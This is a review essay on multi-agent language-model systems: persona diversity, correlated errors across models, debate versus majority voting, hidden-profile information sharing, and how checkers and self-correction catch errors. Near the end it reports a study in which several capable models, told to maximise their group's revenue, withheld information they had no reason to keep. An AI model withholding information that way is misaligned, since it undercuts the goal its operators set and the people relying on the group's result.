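The simplest way to make copies of a model differ is to give them different personas. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of personas by changing only these descriptions and keeping the pool of models the same. On a test of school-level word problems, varied personas raised the accuracy of a vote by 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points. The scores are all multiples of 1/126, so these gains appear to be between one and five questions. The paper also reports that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones, but there diversity includes different models and tools as well as personas.

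Other work suggests that a persona changes how an agent sounds more than how it errs. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models detailed human profiles and tested them on personality, moral reasoning and self-introductions. In every model, the simulated people clustered in ways that real people don't. Fine-tuning the models to play personas made the simulated people even less varied. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) found that the engagement an agent received in a simulated social network depended more on its underlying model than on its persona.

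Personas do seem to help when the goal is variety. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) finds that more widely spread personas are associated with more varied answers on creative tasks, which may be useful for a group looking for ideas to test. A role can also give an agent different evidence, as when the tester runs the code, and this makes agents' errors differ more reliably than describing who each agent is.

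### Different models, similar mistakes

If roles don't do enough, operators can combine models from different developers, but these share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that, on a newer test, the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

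A shared developer or architecture explains only part of the overlap in models' errors. Kim and colleagues found that both made errors more alike, but also that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no greater similarity among related models in its smaller sample. Pairs with the same pretraining lineage agreed on 42.0% of shared errors, compared with 43.9% for unrelated pairs.

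Some of the agreement is probably not error, because when two good models reject the reference answer in the same way, the reference answer may be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the average correlation between different models' biases on Fermi problems fell from 0.63 to 0.41, which is still large, once they removed questions with implausible reference answers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member alone scored 71.8%, while independent judges with the same accuracy profiles would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall across the datasets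 Kohli tried. The answer counted as correct here was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the panel's errors may be a shared reading of an ambiguous sentence.

Correlations between pairs can also fail to show how often all the members of a group are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and no two of them have correlated errors. Under the formula, they count as three full voters. Yet all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen (2026) therefore measured joint failure directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, using 67 models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 5.2%, more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote or other rule for choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%, just as no such rule can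 beat pass@n.

Multiple-choice questions can also hide a joint failure, because some models may guess the right option by luck, just as lucky guesses inflate pass@n. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with the options removed, and on ten of them every model was wrong. With the options present, there was no question that every model missed.

### Which base model a mixed group exceeds

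A group of different models has no single base model. It may beat its average member, its best member, or some larger model outside the group, and these are very different achievements. Majority votes usually manage only the easiest of them:

| Group | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strong models chosen to work well together (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 61.0% | 86.8% | 83.2% |
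| Five small models from different developers (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 31.9% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |

On the Colombian test, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models too often outvoted the best one when it was right. The fairest substitute for a base model in this comparison is therefore the group's best model for the task, given as much compute as the whole group.

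In a method called Mixture-of-Agents, several models propose answers and another model combines them into a new one, rather than taking a vote. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that a mixture of open models outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues replaced the six different proposers with six samples from the best one, and the score rose from 59.1 to 65.7.

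Li and colleagues found that quality and diversity both improve results, but quality matters more, and adding weaker models for diversity lowers quality. Even when the mixtures drew on three models that specialized in different subjects, only two of 13 beat repeated samples from the best all-round model, and by less than half a point. Choosing the right specialist for each subject beat every mixture.

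Mixing models looks better when they are about equally good. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best single model. The mixed trio's errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the single model's samples, and the trio scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. The advantage was smaller, and not statistically significant, on mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that, among the changes they tried, only mixing model families raised the limit on how many independent agents a group is worth.

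*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. Feng and colleagues collected 61 specialised models from academic researchers and combined up to 32 of them in 14 ways. The best combinations beat the strongest member for each task. They also beat Llama 3.1 405B by an average of 17%, although it has 2.4 times as many parameters as the 32 models together. To separate the effect of diversity from that of group size, the researchers replaced eight copies of one model with eight different models, and performance rose by 14.5%. Most of the contributed models descend from a few common families, so much of the useful difference between them must have come from later training.

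Some combinations also solved over 15% of the problems that all 32 members had failed individually. Thirty-two attempts by the strongest member solved less than 4% of them. That is a stronger baseline than one attempt, but repeated attempts by each of the 32 would be a harder test, since a weaker specialist may solve on its third try what the strongest model never solves. The three best methods also retrained the members' weights during the collaboration, rather than only combining finished models. Routing each question to one member often got worse as the pool grew, because the right member became harder to pick.

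## When exchanging information helps more than working apart

A vote counts the members' answers but leaves out their reasons and any information that only some of them have. Premise 2 is that sharing these reasons and information is worth the tokens it takes. For agents whose weights stay fixed, that depends mainly on whether the members start out knowing different things.

### How a debate works

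The best-known form of exchange is multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues helped to popularise with a 2024 conference paper, *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate*. In a typical version, several copies of one model go through these steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, and writes a new answer.
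3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer counts.

Debate is meant to help an agent notice its mistake when it reads a correct solution. Debates often beat a single agent, but the group could already take a majority vote at the end of step 1. A fair test of debate is therefore whether the later rounds improve on that vote.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran this test with five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. With a small Qwen model, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the vote before any debate 76.9%, and the best of nine debate designs 73.8%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did the most harm in plain arithmetic. A vote on the Qwen agents' first answers was right 99% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% after the agents had all read one another's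 work and to 67% after another round, well below the 81% a single agent scored. Debate beat the vote on a few sets. On the medical questions, the best Qwen debate scored 81.6% and the vote 79.4%, though with Llama the vote scored higher.

### Why talking can leave the average where it was

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a theorem. In their model, each agent in effect carries an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, it draws a ball at random, gives the answer for that colour and puts the ball back. It then adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer it reads, including its own.

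Take five agents whose urns each hold ten balls, six of them in the colour of the right answer. Each agent is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five answers are right. An agent that reads all five adds, on average, three right balls and two wrong ones. Its urn now has nine right balls out of 15, which is still 0.6. In general, if an urn holds S balls, the agent reads n answers and everyone is right with probability p, the expected share of right balls after the round is

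(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

In a single debate, the share rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five first answers are right, and falls to 6/15, or 40%, if all five are wrong. Over many debates, the rises and falls cancel out. Mathematicians call the share a martingale because its expected next value always equals its present value.

Voting does raise accuracy. In this example, with only two possible answers, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round of debate is right 67.5% of the time. Debate leaves the average agent no better than before, and it makes the agents more likely to be wrong together because all five have added the same balls to their urns. In this model, the whole gain comes from the vote, and the debate only uses up tokens. In the experiments too, the five agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

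### What lets a debate overtake the vote

The theorem assumes that an agent gives every answer it reads the same weight, right or wrong. But an agent that can follow an argument may find a correct one more convincing than a wrong one. If each right answer added two balls to the urn and each wrong answer added one, three right answers and two wrong ones would raise the share of right balls from 6/10 to 12/18, or 67%, and the share would tend to keep rising. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift towards the right answer in this way if agents weigh answers by stated confidence and the confident answers are more often right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar drift from an agent's own critique of what it reads, and trains models to produce better critiques.

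The theorem also assumes that an agent is as likely to be right as the average of the agents it reads. A weak agent that reads strong ones improves on average, but the strong ones get worse on average by reading it. Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's belief still does not rise on average.

A rival theorem by Hu and colleagues makes the opposite assumption about how agents read each other's responses. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the two. In Hu's model, a single response that strongly fits the right underlying idea raises the expected correctness of the next round, so a debate with one good start can outperform the vote. The mathematics doesn't show which assumption fits a real model, and the answer seems to vary between models. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debates among copies of Qwen2.5-3B behave much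 like the urns, while debates among copies of the newer Qwen3-4B still outperform the vote.

*PACE* turns this into a formula that researchers can apply to a record of a debate. Let c be the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer in a round, and d the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. If these chances stay constant, debate moves the members' accuracy towards

c / (c + d)

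If agents in a debate correct 20% of their errors and abandon 10% of their right answers, their accuracy rises if it starts below about 67% and falls if it starts above that. Debate can therefore help a model on hard questions and hurt it on easy ones.

Choi and colleagues measured how much a debate could gain if no agent ever gave up a right answer. They froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which requires knowing the solution. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. They also tried rules that don't require knowing the solution. One had agents adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. It raised the Qwen model's average in two-round debates from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the simple vote's 76.9%.

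### When every member has the same facts

If all members of a group read the same question and have no other source, their messages can't contain evidence that the other members lack. *PACE* proves that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from such messages. Real models are not ideal and can benefit from thinking longer, but they can do that alone.

He and colleagues tested three existing methods on six benchmarks where every agent sees the whole question. The methods were debate, a shared record (a blackboard) with a queue of sub-tasks, and a coordinator that delegated work to the other agents. With agents built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, no method reliably beat a vote that used the same number of tokens. On software repair, all three trailed by 17 to 51 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from how the researchers adapted the methods, since they counted whatever answer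 a group had recorded when it stopped. With a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, four agents scored 90.9% on graduate-level science questions using a blackboard and 89.9% using debate, but neither score was a confirmed gain over one agent.

*PACE* re-examined 123 published comparisons in which a group had beaten a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the group lost its advantage when compared with several independent attempts. Most of the nine studies it covers set out to question multi-agent methods, so this share may be higher than in the field as a whole.

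In another version of the debate, each agent received messages about unrelated questions instead of its peers' real messages. On a broad knowledge test, a small Llama model scored 56.7% with the real messages and 55.0% with the irrelevant ones, so it did nearly as well with nothing relevant to read. In the real debates, all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. This is a serious drawback for a group meant to learn from disagreement, because once all the agents agree, they have no sign of an error to look for.

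### When each member holds different facts

Suppose the airline's four agents must choose a payment provider. All of them know three advantages of provider A and one of provider B, and each knows a different drawback of A. On its own, each agent prefers A, because it sees three advantages and one drawback for A and only one advantage for B. Together they know of four drawbacks, which outweigh A's three advantages, so B is the better choice.

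Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and Garold Stasser and William Titus studied it in groups of people in the 1980s. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a later meta-analysis, which found that such groups talk much more about facts all members know than about facts only one member knows, and find the right answer far less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used the idea to build HiddenBench, the test introduced earlier, and adapted five of its 65 decisions from experiments on people.

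He and colleagues gave these decisions to groups of four 27-billion-parameter agents. What the agents passed on made a large difference:

| What members exchange | Accuracy | Budget (in independent agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a blackboard | 36.9% | 8.6 |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 |
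| All facts, with comments attached | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Private facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 |
| *One agent with all the facts, at an equal budget* | *94.2%* | |

The debating agents did worse than the agents that forwarded only facts, even though they used more tokens. Their messages contained conclusions drawn from partial evidence, and the agents that received them adopted those conclusions without getting the facts they lacked. Even comments attached to a complete set of facts did some harm. In one case, an argument misled an agent that already had all the facts it needed.

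The last two rows show the near-tie described earlier. The software also helped the group by accepting a forwarded line only if it was one of the task's listed facts. An airline's agents would have no such list, so they would have to work out which of the many things they know are worth sending.

That can be hard to do alone. *PACE* gives the example of three coin flips, where the task is to work out whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the flips doesn't help at all unless the third is also known. An agent that kept quiet because it judged its own flip useless would make the problem unsolvable.

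*PACE* ran a hidden-profile test with a small Llama model. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. The group scored 18.2% after debating, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one agent with all the facts scored 92.5% using about a thirtieth of the tokens. The group did better with irrelevant messages than with real ones, scoring 24.8%. When an agent had chosen a wrong option and all four peers named the same one, it changed its answer only 4% of the time.

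Stronger models do better, but the improvement is uneven. *Consilience* reports that among the 15 models in the HiddenBench study, neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted success. Anthropic found a clearer trend among its own models, which it tested in groups of four on choices such as whom to hire. Groups of its Mythos 5 model picked the better of two options in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of its other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, whichever model it was, so spreading the facts across a group lowered accuracy somewhat for Mythos 5 and much more for the others.

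Anthropic also ran an almost opposite test, in which an agent relied on four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the correct route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. An agent needs to trust a lone dissenter in a hidden profile but distrust a lone liar here, so simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical would improve one result and worsen the other.

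Groups can have a similar advantage when the facts are open to everyone but too numerous for one agent to read. He et al. built questions whose answers were scattered across many documents, and limited each agent to 12 actions. Four agents that organised themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20.0%. The score was 93.0% under a designed plan in which three agents each read a share of the documents and a fourth combined their findings. The limit on actions created much of the group's advantage over a single agent, since no single agent could open everything it needed. He et al. had also selected questions that one agent usually failed under that limit.

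### Agents that form their own hubs

He and colleagues also used HiddenBench to test whether identical agents could find a good arrangement themselves. This time, each agent could read only one message, but it could give its right to read to another agent.

Groups of the 27-billion-parameter model scored 49.6% without transfers of reading rights and 67.7% with them. Most agents gave their reading rights away, and in about a third of the runs one agent collected enough to read every fact. That agent became a hub, making decisions much as a single agent with all the facts would and sending its analysis to the rest. When the agents could also plan before they started reading, the score rose to 82.2%, close to the 86.3% of groups in which the researchers had appointed the hub.

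Agents that organised themselves spent about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, mostly negotiating transfers or waiting for the hub. These groups used about twice as many tokens as those with an appointed hub, and none had a confirmed lead over the pass@n of independent agents using the same number of tokens. In another setup, the model read the rules in advance and wrote instructions for its own group. The instructions described the same hub, and groups that followed them scored 87.9% with less than half the tokens.

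Of the six models tested, only this one formed hubs often. Three smaller or related Qwen models and the larger GLM-4.5-Air never did. Agents running gpt-oss-120b transferred reading rights in more than a third of runs but formed hubs in under 5%. One model's success on a task with an artificial limit on reading is weak evidence that groups in general will organise themselves well.

### Tasks with many steps

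Agents that repair software or research a company take many steps, and one agent's step often depends on another's result. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compared a single agent with four kinds of group on such tasks. In one kind, the agents worked separately and software combined their output. In the other three, they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. The study tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five architectures (counting the single agent) and three model families, with the same prompts, tools and compute budgets throughout.

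Its preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the results by benchmark:

| Task | Single agent | Best group reported |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting tasks are hard to divide usefully. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory.

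Coordination also left less of the budget for the task itself. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, while groups with both a coordinator and direct discussion took 44.3. Since the total budget was the same, each turn had to be much shorter. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and extrapolating the fitted curve gives about 157 turns for a group of ten. This suggests why adding members can make a group worse even if every member is competent.

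The published study concludes that the best predictor of whether a group will help is how well a single agent performs. If that agent's accuracy is above a certain level, which the preprint puts at about 45%, adding more agents is unlikely to improve the result. This rule was correct in 94% of cases on software repair and command-line work.

The 45% figure is imprecise. It is the point in a regression where the estimated effect of adding agents changes from positive to negative. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate it by dividing one coefficient (0.040) by another (0.236), but the 95% interval for the smaller one runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 94% success rate represents 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with only 20 tasks each. The table also shows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Groups gained a little on office tasks,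 where the single agent was at 63%, and almost nothing on command-line work, where it was at 34%. Whether a task divides into parts seems to matter at least as much. The published version fairly describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### When small agents beat a large one

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested an orchestrator with a few specialised sub-agents. The tasks were in the style of GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require search and other tools. Groups of small models consistently beat much larger single models, even when the larger models had the same kind of tools. The orchestrator's ability mattered most. Letting it reason at length produced the largest gains, while letting the sub-agents do so helped little or made results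 worse.

This is good evidence that organisation can make up for using a smaller model. It doesn't directly show whether a group can outperform its own base model, because the group and the single agent used different base models. The results also suggest that the orchestrator did most of the reasoning. The sub-agents helped mainly by fetching and processing what it requested, which fits the success of hubs and coordinators elsewhere.

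### Whether better models move the threshold

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the current best. Their threshold is a level of accuracy on a task, so models will pass it on more tasks as they improve. Some tasks that were worth giving to a group in 2025 may now suit a single agent, and a group might now help with tasks that used to be hopeless.

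The threshold itself could also move. If a better model corrects 30% of its errors after reading its peers' answers and abandons only 5% of its right answers, the formula for debate gives a break-even point of 86%, compared with 67% in the earlier example. If the model instead solves more problems alone but is as easily swayed as before, the break-even point stays the same and the model is more likely to start above it.

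More capable models don't always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on a task in which they lost nothing by helping others and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they had no reason to. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that were willing to cooperate but did it poorly.

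Coordination still takes extra tokens with a newer model. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* tested advice for a simulated Mars rover. A group of agents running on GPT-5.5 used 3,160 tokens per decision, compared with 548 for a single agent, and the group's overall results were no better.

Some newer models work together better than older ones on shared software projects. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models did worse together than one did alone. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, with a forum and a common code repository. In groups of 80, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted,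 but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces were hard to understand. Newer models got in each other's way less often, but the experiment doesn't show that they gained by working together, because Anthropic did not report how a single agent would have done with the same budget.

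## How a group can tell that an answer is wrong

A vote or a debate can end without anyone finding out which answers were wrong. A group that learns from its errors has to identify them, or it will learn its mistakes along with its good work. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) describe the general problem in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A model trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output will be no different from its predecessor if the training works perfectly. If the training works imperfectly, the model changes, but nothing ensures that the change is an improvement.

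A group can get the missing signal from several sources, listed here roughly from the most dependable to the least:

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and tests | Every step of a proof is valid, or a program behaves correctly in the cases tested | A theorem that isn't the one intended, or a case that no test covers |
| Game scores | Which side won | Which moves deserve the credit |
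| Agreement among agents | Several attempts reached the same answer | Errors that the agents share |
| Another model's judgement | A second model finds the answer convincing | Errors that the two models share |
| The same model's judgement | The model still accepts its own answer | Any error with a lasting cause, such as a false belief |

The order of the last three can change. For example, agreement among thirty copies of one model may be weaker evidence than the judgment of a single different model that has the right documents.

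Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often agreement misleads. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept a given false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% of them if their errors are independent, and 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that, even after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

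A group can detect some of these shared errors without knowing any of the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. These contradictions showed that at least 11% of the claims both models accepted were false. But the method can't detect the error when both models consistently get the comparison backwards.

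### How much a checker adds

Suppose a model answers each question correctly 40% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. So 36 of the 48 accepted answers, or 75%, are right.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define it as

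gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Here J is the average score, u_g is the verifier's rating of an answer, and w turns that rating into a weight. The expression f[w(u_g)] stands for the generator's answers after this weighting. If accepted answers get weight 1 and rejected answers get weight 0, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the example, it is 75 − 40 = 35 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. In the example, that is 35/60, or 58%.

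Now suppose the checker shares some of the generator's misunderstandings. The shared ones cause half of the 60 wrong answers, and the checker accepts 90% of that half. It still accepts only 20% of the other half. It therefore accepts 27 + 6 = 33 wrong answers along with the 36 right ones, so only 52% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap shrinks from 35 points to 12. If the checker shared every misunderstanding, it would accept 90% of all answers, right or wrong, and the gap would be zero.

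Running a checker with shared blind spots a second time helps little. The accuracy of the answers it accepts rises only from 52% to 56%, because it cannot detect most of the remaining errors. If the first checker's errors are random, running it again on the answers it accepted raises their accuracy from 75% to 93%.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models that had only been pretrained grade their own answers, 128 for each question. On mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every grading method, although they got some of the answers right. When the models explained their grades, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

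The gap depended on the task as much as on the model. On trivia questions, it stayed below one percentage point for models of every size, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited. One 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it accepted were right.

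Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) partly qualify the result on trivia in *The Future of Facts*. They taught invented facts to eight models and found that each model learned to recognise a fact before it could produce it, though this gap usually closed later. After they taught the models a new answer to replace the old one, the models gave the new answer when asked the question, but confirmed both answers when asked to check them. If an airline changed its baggage limit and retrained its agents in this way, the programmer might write the new limit while the reviewer still approved code with the old one.

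### Self-criticism and separate critics

The simplest checker is the model that wrote the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, and GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5%.

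When the researchers stopped self-correction as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Some of that gain may come from elimination, because being told to try again on a multiple-choice question rules out an option. But the comparison suggests that the models' main weakness was judging which answers needed changing. Huang and colleagues also traced some earlier reports of successful self-correction to poor first prompts. On one writing task, a complete first prompt scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

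This result is now partly out of date, because many newer models check their work before they answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For the newer models, a separate round of self-checking added almost nothing.

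Reviews have also become less harmful. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), models kept correcting errors over several rounds of revision and rarely changed right answers to wrong ones. An explicit self-critique raised a small model's score from 55.6% to 58.0% on one mathematics test and from 0% to 6.7% on a competition, a gain of only two problems out of 30.

Models can still overlook an error because it appears in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that 14 open models often missed errors in their own answers but corrected the same errors when they came from someone else, with an average blind-spot rate of 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the answer cut that rate by 89.3%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) takes this as a sign that the models have the ability to correct themselves but don't normally use it.

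If so, a copy that never saw the work in progress should make a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reports that matched a planted error. A reviewer in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session did worse than the fresh reviewer, scoring 21.7%. Every kind of reviewer missed more than two thirds of the planted errors.

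A different model is usually better at checking an answer than the model that wrote it. Lu and colleagues had 37 models solve problems and check their own and one another's solutions. Checking improved results most when the solver and checker came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked its own solutions. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled their own work. Reinforcement learning made the models better at checking solutions from other families but more inclined to accept their own mistakes.

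Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from mixing model families. They read models' judgements of fixed claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they read the judgements another way. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because none of the models here had written the claims, so a bias towards their own reasoning had little chance to appear. Using a checker from a different family seems to help much more with that bias than with errors that most models make.

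Even a judge with a different design may repeat those common errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, as Kim and colleagues also found.

Specialised training can help a critic. In *ToolRM* (2025), a small Qwen model wrote instructions for software tools and revised them after reading a critique. Its accuracy rose by 9.4 points with a critic that had no specialised training, and by 11.4 points with the same critic after training. Both critics were reasoning models and the model they criticised was not, so much of the gain may come from extra thinking. A critic also can't supply knowledge that it lacks, a point that *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement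 Learning* (2026), a survey, makes about models that criticise themselves.

The information available to a critic may matter more than any of these factors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a judge's connection to the task has more effect than the choice of judge or its tuning. For example, a critic that has not seen the airline's refund policy cannot notice that the code breaks it, whichever company trained the model.

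### Whether copies can add information

Information theory offers a more basic objection to groups of copies. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state it formally. Let X be whatever makes answers right or wrong, Zₜ the model after t rounds of training, and Dₜ the text that this model produces. If the next model learns only from that text, everything it learns about X has passed through Zₜ:

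X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

where I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Adding more copies with the same prompts doesn't help, because their messages contain no evidence that the others lack.

Li, Sun and Deng created such a closed loop by repeatedly training a judge on its own verdicts. The judge accepted fewer answers after each round and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the answers stayed the same. Each critique looked reasonable on its own, so nothing inside the loop revealed the drift.

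One reply is that useful groups are rarely closed. If the next model also learns from an outside signal S, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information S provides about X beyond what the model already contains. A test run, a web search, an experiment or a customer's complaint can provide facts that no member of the group had.

Li, Sun and Deng also count a fixed judge as an outside signal, and cite an Anthropic system in which a fixed evaluator produced large gains over a single agent that judged its own work. But a fixed judge must also have information that the generator lacks. A frozen copy of the original model can keep the group's standards from drifting, but in the first round it has exactly the same information as the generator, so the last term is zero.

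The other reply is that the inequality ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. In information theory, the number 8,051 already contains its prime factors because it determines them, but someone who hasn't done the divisions doesn't know that they are 83 and 97. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data, and shows that computation can increase it. It gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The program's only inputs were a simple learning algorithm and the rules of each game, so by the classical measures it learned almost nothing, yet it became better than any human player. Language models may have similar unused potential. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a few examples can bring out strong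 reasoning that is latent in pretrained weights.

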